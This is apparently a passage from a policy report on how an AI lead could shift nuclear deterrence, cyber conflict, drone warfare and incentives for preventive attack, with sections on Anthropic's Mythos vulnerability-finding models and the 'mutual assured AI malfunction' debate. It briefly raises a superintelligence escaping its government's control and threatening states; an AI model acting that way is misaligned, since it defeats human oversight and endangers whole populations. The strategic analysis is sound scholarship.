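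Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, is more impressed by what AI can already find. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, has made it possible to track moving targets that were once safe, including submarines and many missiles. Bracken compares this to car insurers using a phone app to learn a customer's driving habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. The comparison is imperfect because missile crews, unlike the insurers' customers, don't agree to be tracked and try to avoid predictable habits.

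### Why 95 per cent might not be enough

According to a summary of Rodriguez's interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, most leaders would refuse to attempt a first strike even if it were 95 per cent effective, because the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage. Leaders would also have to trust the 95 per cent estimate, which no one could check. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and be sure enough to attack.

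A "95 per cent effective" strike can mean one that destroys 95 per cent of a rival's weapons, which leaves retaliation likely. It can also mean one with a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them, which leaves only a 5 per cent chance of any retaliation.

A formula from Tan shows how tempting a strike of the latter kind could be. Let π be the chance of complete success, D the loss from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. The strike is worthwhile on average only if the prize is greater than

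[I + (1 − π)D] / π

If the attack itself would do the attacker little harm compared with retaliation, a 95 per cent chance of success makes a strike worthwhile on average for any prize worth more than one-nineteenth of the loss from retaliation. At 99 per cent, the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth. A leader who believed these odds and cared only about the average result might therefore attack to gain lasting dominance. The case against a strike is that leaders are unwilling to risk their cities on such an average, and that nobody can show that the true chance is 95 per cent rather than 60.

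But American policy has always placed some value on partial success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars who think a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal is pointless and officials who favour "damage limitation". The officials see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and they think being able to limit damage makes American threats more believable.

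The ability to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's missiles would matter most to a leader who already expected nuclear war. In peacetime, a strike that left the rival with 15 missiles would expose a country that had been safe to disaster. In a severe crisis, the same leader might compare those 15 missiles with the 300 the rival seemed about to launch. Fearon thinks a planned peacetime strike is unlikely and considers mutual fear during a crisis the greater danger.

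### Fast progress and slow defenders

Very fast AI progress would give a rival less time to protect its weapons. Lalwani says this could change the calculation about nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy expects slow adoption to hold the leader back too, especially because a disarming strike would require so much caution. Fearon thinks his argument holds whether AGI arrives early or late, although he accepts that an early arrival could cause more panic.

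*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about the threatened state's prospects. The Columbia-class submarines are due to serve until late in the century, and it is unclear whether engineers could fix the weaknesses that AI might find in them. This could be a problem for the United States even if it stays ahead in AI, because it keeps a much higher share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, 2025).

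Defenders have been slow to respond before. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, so from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could track them better than most people realised. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 also found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Many Americans in the 1980s believed the United States was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. It did not attack, and Winter-Levy says its advantage at sea never came close to making a complete first strike possible.

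Bracken thinks such advantages will be brief, because rivals copy each new technology or find something better. That is reassuring if the rival needs only netting and decoys, which it can make in months, but less so if it needs a new class of submarine.

### Smaller arsenals

Much of the confidence in nuclear deterrence comes from the large and varied forces of the United States and Russia. Fearon's conclusion applies to states with "well-postured" forces, arranged so that enough would survive an attack. A state with a few dozen missiles, little warning of an attack and no submarines at sea may not have such forces. American missile defence could probably already stop a single intercontinental missile, according to Lalwani, but its success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo.

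Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop all of North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's. If AI made such a system ten times cheaper, it would cost $350 billion. A lead in AI might therefore threaten a small arsenal years before it threatened a large one.

Alliances make an AI lead harder to exploit. Pimpale notes that an attacker might have to disarm several countries at once if they had promised to defend each other. A small nuclear power can also threaten a nearby ally of the attacker. North Korea, for example, could hit Seoul with conventional missiles even if it lost all its nuclear weapons.

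### What fear can do by itself

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's missiles and submarines could undermine deterrence. The state may respond by building more warheads, and its rival may then try to match them.

Other responses raise the risk of launching by mistake. The state may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It may also let junior officers decide to launch, in case an enemy intercepts or blocks messages from the capital. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with fewer resources and less experience handling nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

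In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state has only minutes to make that judgement. If false alarms are rare but unavoidable, even a small rise in the share of them that lead to a launch could add more danger than the rival's AI did.

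A fearful state may also rely more on machines. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that automated retaliation appeals to states that expect a first strike to destroy their command systems. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might attract weaker states that are losing ground. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts more generally that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. There is little evidence to test this yet, because armed forces are only beginning to use modern AI for nuclear tasks.

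Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on planning, operations, office work and intelligence analysis, and it used AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. China and the United States have both said publicly that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. But software that helps analysts find targets in Iran could also help them look for missile launchers elsewhere. A rival therefore has some reason to worry when the Pentagon adopts it, even if nobody there plans to use it against nuclear forces.

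The arsenals are already growing for other reasons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their nuclear forces to fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of any further build-up came from fear of AI, but a rival would have to plan for the extra missiles either way.

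## What could an AI lead do in cyber and conventional conflict?

An AI lead could help a state break into a rival's networks or defeat a non-nuclear neighbour long before it threatened anyone's nuclear weapons. A large gap has already appeared in cyber security. For several weeks in the spring of 2026, about 50 organisations and a handful of government bodies could use a model that was much better at finding software flaws than any model on public sale. There is no equally clear case in conventional war, where the best evidence comes from drones, many of which owed little to AI.

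### What Anthropic's Mythos models could do

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner does not want, such as read private files or shut down a machine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic said then that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

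Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking skill. But the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

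### Who had access and who did not

Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could use it to repair important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Computer Weekly reported that British banks got access at the end of April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, some of them in the power, water and health care sectors.

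The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. Officials reportedly worried about security, and also that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own work, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*.

Access could also end suddenly. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to approved users. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order affected even the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin,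 2026) reports that some early users, including the technology company Cisco, kept the older Preview. About 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Being an American ally did not guarantee access. AISI had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April, but of eight European national cyber agencies that POLITICO asked that month, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The Decoder attributes much of the difference to expertise, since AISI has more than 100 technical staff while the EU's AI Office had struggled to hire. Access also varied within the American government, where CISA, which helps to protect the country's civilian networks, had no access at first although other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

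The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, expected to join Glasswing in June. After the export order, Anthropic told ENISA that this was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but could not access the newer version 5.1, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports. ENISA was not entirely dependent on Anthropic, though, as it already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

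Anthropic bars anyone in China from using its products. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the June order to fears that China would get the models anyway, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised this concern in their talks.

### How a flaw becomes a window of vulnerability

A software flaw becomes dangerous when someone finds it, and it stays dangerous for each user until that user installs a repair, or patch. Before users can do that, the finder has to report the flaw to whoever maintains the software, and the maintainer has to write, test and publish the patch.

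A country can fall behind in finding software flaws, fixing them or installing the patches. If nobody with a strong AI model has examined the software in its power stations, an attacker may be the first to find a flaw in it. An understaffed maintainer may leave a report of a flaw unread. Hospitals or ministries that install patches slowly remain exposed after the flaw becomes public.

When a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then work out how to attack computers that haven't installed it. Suppose this takes them two days. A country that takes a week to install the patch is exposed for five days, while a country that takes 60 days is exposed for 58. This difference can exist even if both countries run the same software and neither is ahead in AI. If AI cuts the attackers' work from two days to two hours, even the faster country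 is exposed for almost the whole week.

A state that finds a software flaw can also keep it secret, but if the secret leaks, other states can use the flaw against countries that are slow to install the patch. The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, and a month later hackers leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May the WannaCry attack used that tool to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

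Rival countries often run the same programs, so a patch from an American company also protects Chinese users who install it. A state that uses its AI lead to repair common software therefore gives up part of its advantage. It keeps an advantage only in the flaws it hides and in software that its rival alone uses.

### Flaws recorded, fixed and exploited in 2026

AI made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

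| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the model, at all levels of severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, though many were less serious than the model had rated them. The longest delays came after this checking. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

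Six months later the backlog was larger. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, though the true figure is probably higher because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Large companies can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

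Hurried patching can cause failures too. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence blamed hurried patching for an outage at the NSA in November.

So far, attacks have not increased faster than these discoveries. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

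However, when the total number of flaws doubles, a steady share means that attackers exploit twice as many. At 1.4 per cent, they would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. A government preparing for war would try to keep its best attacks in reserve, so this statistic is a better guide to crime than to what a state could do on the first day of a conflict.

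### How quickly the edge spread

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The best public test of that forecast is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The lower score is still more than twice the 33 per cent its predecessor achieved.

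Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models are about equally good at hacking, Anthropic's lead over anyone with enough chips lasted that long, which is close to the general lag in cyber skills. One test can't establish that they are equal, and Anthropic had newer versions by then. But a state doesn't need the best model to find a flaw that an older one could find. In November, thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview had found still had no recorded patch, and anyone could download a strong model to look for them.

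### What a cyber edge could do in a war

Breaking into networks rarely decides a war by itself. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine began receiving Starlink satellite terminals within days, and the Russian advance on Kyiv failed. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

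Weisiger accepts that AI is more likely to outdo people in cyber operations than anywhere else in war. But he argues that the precautions states already take against human hackers would also limit AI, and that no AI could reliably get past an air gap. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, did cross an air gap and damage centrifuges at an Iranian plant around 2010, but someone probably had to carry it inside on a portable drive. A stronger model might improve such a program, but the attacker would still need a way to get it into the building.

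Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects any leap in attack to come with a leap in defence, because the same AI could find and disable an enemy's hidden tools. He thinks the overall effect is unclear if both sides have equal AI. The danger is greater in the months when only one side has the new model, or when both have it but one is slow to patch.

### Azerbaijan's drones in 2020

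In September 2020 Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within its internationally recognised borders that Armenians had controlled since the early 1990s. In 44 days it retook much of the territory it had lost. It used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, to destroy tanks, artillery and air defences. Azerbaijan was not a leading power, but it gained an edge over its neighbour by buying weapons that other countries had designed.

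Little of that edge came from AI. People flew the TB2s remotely and picked out targets on video. The Harop, one of the loitering munitions, could home in on radar signals by itself, but this did not require modern AI. Azerbaijan also flew old biplanes without pilots over the front to draw fire from Armenian air defences and reveal where they were. Many of those defences were Soviet systems poor at stopping small, slow aircraft.

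Azerbaijan had other advantages. Its oil money had paid for a long military build-up, and Turkey gave it strong support. Azerbaijan captured Shusha, the hilltop town whose fall effectively ended the war, mainly with infantry on foot, in poor weather that limited drone use.

Azerbaijan had also wanted the territory back for a quarter of a century, since long before it had the drones, and negotiations had achieved little. Drones gave it a cheaper way to fight a war it already had reasons to fight, against an opponent that had not yet learned to cope with them.

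### Ukraine's drones and targeting software

AI has played a larger part in Ukraine. In 2022 Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a tool from the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. This helped it hit Russian positions accurately from long range as it retook the city of Kherson, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that by 2026 Ukraine's software could identify targets almost in real time from satellites, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones.

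Ferguson reports that Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. The strike figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in showing success. They are also weak evidence of AI's contribution, because people still pilot many of the drones. Ferguson attributes much of the success to factors other than AI. Ukrainian manufacturers hear directly from units at the front and change their designs within weeks, while Russia's institutions are slow and corrupt.

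Azerbaijan and Ukraine both gained from adopting early what others had invented, though neither had built a frontier model. This is some evidence that a lead in adoption can matter more than a lead in research. But an advantage that depends on others can be fragile. For example, in March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week.

Ferguson expects early adopters like these to lose ground to the great powers, because huge drone fleets will need huge data centres to control them. He writes that "AI strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals". The recent war between the United States and Iran seems to contradict him, since in his own view the United States lost it. He attributes the loss to the American armed forces' failure to adopt drones and AI properly. He may be right, but this explanation makes his claim hard to test, because he could blame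 any great power's defeat on poor adoption.

### Does better targeting favour attack or defence?

Weisiger thinks AI could make a well-supplied defensive position even harder to attack. An attacker has to gather forces and move them, which makes them easy to see and hit, while a defender can spread out and hide. The front line in Ukraine supports this view. Ferguson describes a belt there, about 20 miles (32 kilometres) wide, in which a person may survive only minutes.

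In Nagorno-Karabakh, however, drones helped the attacker break through prepared defences. This was probably because Armenian forces had few ways to stop them, whereas Russia and Ukraine have both filled the front with jammers, nets and drones of their own. If so, AI targeting helps an attacker most before its opponent has adopted countermeasures.

The answer also depends on what the attacker wants. Ukraine's long-range drones can hit targets up to 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) away and have damaged Russia's oil industry, because refineries can't be hidden or moved. AI may therefore make it easier to damage a country from a distance, even as it makes conquest harder.

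### Taiwan

China has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and ships on open water are easier to find than soldiers in a forest. Taiwan would try to sink the ships with drones, mines and missiles fired from trucks, and China would try to find and destroy the trucks before the fleet sailed. Fearon suggests that AI might also give defenders much more sophisticated mines.

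Better targeting would help both sides. Suppose Taiwan has 100 missile trucks, and each one that survives fires one missile. With ordinary targeting, China destroys 50 per cent of the trucks, and each missile has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a ship. If both sides target better, China destroys 80 per cent of the trucks, and each missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a ship.

| Who has better targeting | Trucks that survive | Chance that each missile hits | Average number of hits |
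|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 20 per cent | 10 |
| China only | 20 | 20 per cent | 4 |
| Taiwan only | 50 | 50 per cent | 25 |
| Both | 20 | 50 per cent | 10 |

With these numbers, the two improvements cancel out once both sides have them, though with other numbers one side would gain. The largest differences come when only one side has the better targeting, so in this example who adopts it first matters more than whether it favours attack or defence in the long run. If China adopted it first and its government expected Taiwan to catch up soon, China would have a window of opportunity.

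China would also have reasons to doubt its edge. It has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson thinks it is badly short of combat data for training military AI. An invasion across the Taiwan Strait would be China's first attempt at a very complicated operation, and the United States might help Taiwan. A blockade would depend less on China's targeting and would strain Taiwan's supplies. Taiwan could not replace lost drones and missiles as easily as Ukraine, which shares land borders with friendly countries.

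AI facilities could be attacked in a war over Taiwan even if AI played no part in starting the war. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that either great power might strike the other's AI industry to coerce it or weaken its forces.

### From a technical edge to a usable one

A state has a technical edge when its systems outperform its rival's in tests. The edge is usable only if its forces can win something with it before the rival responds. Weisiger doubts that even AGI would give its first owner a large usable edge over another advanced military. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. In 1940 Germany defeated France by sending its main attack through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might have identified the best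 plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

A new military AI would probably also have blind spots, as today's models do, and an enemy would look for them. If one system gave its owner a great advantage, it would become the enemy's main target. Weisiger therefore expects an army that relies on AI to need constant replacements, and its factories would limit how long it could keep its advantage.

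Ferguson's production figures show how tight that limit could be. He estimates that Ukraine uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. In December 2025 the US Defense Department set a goal of making 300,000 by 2027. At Ukraine's rate of use, those would last 15 to 30 days, however good their guidance software.

Fearon expects new weapons to arrive slowly even with AGI. He suspects that AGI's greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so will depend more on politics and organisation than on the AGI.

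Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely once it exists. He raises the possibility that China would let the United States develop it first, obtain the results through espionage, and then put them to better use. China would then have the practical advantage even though the United States had the best model.

Weisiger's doubts apply least to wars between unequal armies. He expects AI to widen the gap between modern forces and those that have not prepared for modern battle, which was already enormous when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. He adds that much of the benefit would come from faster AI that is well short of AGI. A small state could therefore face a neighbour with a usable military advantage long before either great power had one over the other.

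Cyber operations involve fewer of these delays, so a state might at some point have a usable advantage in cyber conflict but none on the battlefield. It could then seriously harm a rival without being able to defeat it, and the rival could still respond with missiles or troops.

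## Would a government attack to stop or protect an AI lead?

Most governments would probably not start an open war over a rival's AI programme, because the states that lead in AI have nuclear weapons and an attack might only delay the rival's work. War becomes more likely if leaders come to believe that AGI will bring a sudden and lasting military advantage. Few seem to believe this today, although the evidence about Chinese leaders is thin.

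The idea has still reached the press. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributes the proposal in its title to a former Obama administration official. The headline may simplify the proposal, and former officials don't make policy, but Chinese planners can read such coverage.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They do not try to predict whether anyone will build AGI soon, but consider the political effects if progress continues. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of an AI newsletter, quotes the four variables in their framework:

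1. The expected shift in power, including how large, fast and lasting it would be.
2. How well different kinds of preventive action would work.
3. What each kind of action would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting.

In the bargaining model, a large and rapid shift in power can be enough to cause a war, but in this framework leaders also need a workable way to attack and a rival they expect to be hostile.

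In their working paper, Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but compares the chances of preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war", so it also covers limited or secret attacks that never become wars.

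The four variables suggest why the leader might be more likely to attack. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast of what an unused technology will do. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and might use it to make an attack more effective or to protect itself from retaliation. However, the United States did not launch such an attack to protect its nuclear monopoly. The finding is also only that one unlikely attack is more likely than another.

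The odds of a preventive attack depend most on what leaders believe about AGI. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first state to have AGI will stay ahead. They would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that might destroy them. If AGI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

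A rough calculation can combine these beliefs. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance b that its rival's AGI would leave it helpless, and that an attack would have a chance s of preventing this and a chance e of starting a nuclear war. If it considers helplessness and nuclear war equally bad, an attack reduces its expected loss only if s × b is greater than e.

| Chance that the rival's AGI would be decisive (b) | Chance that an attack would prevent this (s) | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
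|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 50 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 7 per cent |

The government would accept 14 times as much risk of nuclear war in the second row as in the first, although neither side's weapons or data centres have changed. In the third row it is as frightened as in the second, but it expects the rival to recover from an attack. If the government thought nuclear war was twice as bad as helplessness, every figure in the last column would be halved.

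### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would not wait for a rival to reach superintelligence, because the rival could either use it to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could threaten them. Other states would therefore sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each state from trying. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

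Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Hendrycks and colleagues both predict that states will behave this way and recommend making the standoff stronger and more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

The comparison with the Cold War has a serious weakness. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear deterrence worked because each side had a second-strike capability and could safely wait. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being ready to strike first, and a state that waits too long may lose its chance to strike.

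Delaney divides the prediction into three premises and puts a probability on each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China might attack, but notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70 per cent |
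| If so, China acts against American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60 per cent |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 per cent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. Multiplying only the first two gives a 42 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack. The difference, about 17 per cent, is the chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

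These figures look much higher than Burdette and Demelash's "low" probability of war, but Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as open strikes. His premises also affect one another. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate forcefully, and the United States might never race openly if it expected an attack. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and moderate changes to them change the result a lot. If each premise were 80 per cent likely, the product would be 51 per cent, and at 40 per cent each it would be about 6 per cent.

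### Would a rival know when to act?

A state can time a threat of attack well only if it knows roughly how advanced its rival's AI is. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney has more confidence in spying, because he expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out. If AI speeds up its own development over months or years, China should have time to notice.

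Even with good spies, a state might not be able to tell how a rival's AI progress will affect it. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than following its development. China might know the size of every American training run and still misjudge whether the resulting AI would threaten its survival.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the United States is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that Chinese intelligence would sound the alarm nine times out of ten if a breakthrough was close and one time out of ten if it wasn't. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct. A cautious government would look for more evidence, but if it thought it had only a few weeks left, it might not have time.

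A government would also struggle to time an attack because there is no clear threshold for acting. The one usually proposed is the start of an intelligence explosion, but Delaney calls even that fuzzy, and the leader could approach it by adding a little more computing power each month. By some definitions, the leading companies have already begun to cross it, and nobody has attacked them.

Defenders of MAIM have answers to this objection, some of which Delaney takes from a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that vague limits can still deter. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably send more aircraft across the border if it were sure of no response. Another is that a state can show its limits by starting with mild action and leaving time to negotiate before it escalates.

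The aircraft example supports the first answer only up to a point. Radar shows when an aircraft has crossed a border, and the defender loses little by waiting if the aircraft does nothing more. A state that fears superintelligence would have no such clear signal, and it would fear losing much more by waiting. Starting gently could also warn the leading state to protect its programme, which would make any later attack less likely to succeed.

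### Recovery and escalation

An attack is worth little if the rival soon recovers. In an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state under attack might also spread its work across many sites or move it to protected ones.

Delaney replies that advanced computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to damage. Protecting it would take time and money, and the laggard could use that time to catch up. Even if most of the victim's chips survived an attack, it might hesitate to use its models in its armed forces if it feared the attacker had tampered with them.

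The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so delaying American companies by six months could close much of the gap. But unless the attack also destroyed much of America's far greater computing power, those companies might soon pull ahead again, now with a government determined to protect them and perhaps to retaliate.

Fear of escalation is probably the best reason to expect restraint. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Delaney warns that an attack on AI data centres might look more serious than the attacker intended, because the centres also serve the wider economy. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, but open strikes on civilian AI projects would break with current practice. Delaney adds that strategic thinking can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd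 in the 1930s.

The American response is hard to predict. Voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI supremacy, which gives a president reason to negotiate. But a president might see backing down as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney thinks a settlement would be more likely if China offered to limit its own AI too. If China attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would have little reason to accept the loss.

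The threat of attack could even speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to race in secret and to suspect the other of doing the same. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They make a good case that MAIM would be least stable when one side thought the other was close to success, though they do not show that it would fail every time.

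In considering whether to encourage MAIM, Delaney compares a future in which it leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a joint slowdown, and one in which the United States reaches superintelligence unopposed. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape human control unless development slows may accept some risk of war for a slowdown, but someone who thinks AI is easy to control, or that nuclear war is the worst possible outcome, will not.

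### Does racing invite an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also give China a reason to attack. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If the Chinese government understood it, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk war to stop it.

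China would have to act before the United States succeeded, because on these assumptions it could not protect itself afterwards. It could attack without accepting certain destruction, since it might hope that a limited attack would bring only a limited response. Katzke and Futerman think the option of a non-nuclear attack could make an attack more likely, because leaders might consider a non-nuclear attack less likely to provoke full retaliation.

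They allow for three ways in which a state could race without much risk of attack:

- Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- It might keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible, because the project would be so large.
- Its rivals might think they could win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the leader could not be sure of winning.

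Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race would also endanger the winner. A government could lose control of a superintelligence, and even if it kept control, whoever directed the system might gain enough power to end democracy at home. They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race and propose a trust dilemma, in which each side most wants mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

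The payoffs below, chosen for illustration, show the difference. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| Choice | Trust dilemma: rival holds back | Trust dilemma: rival races | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

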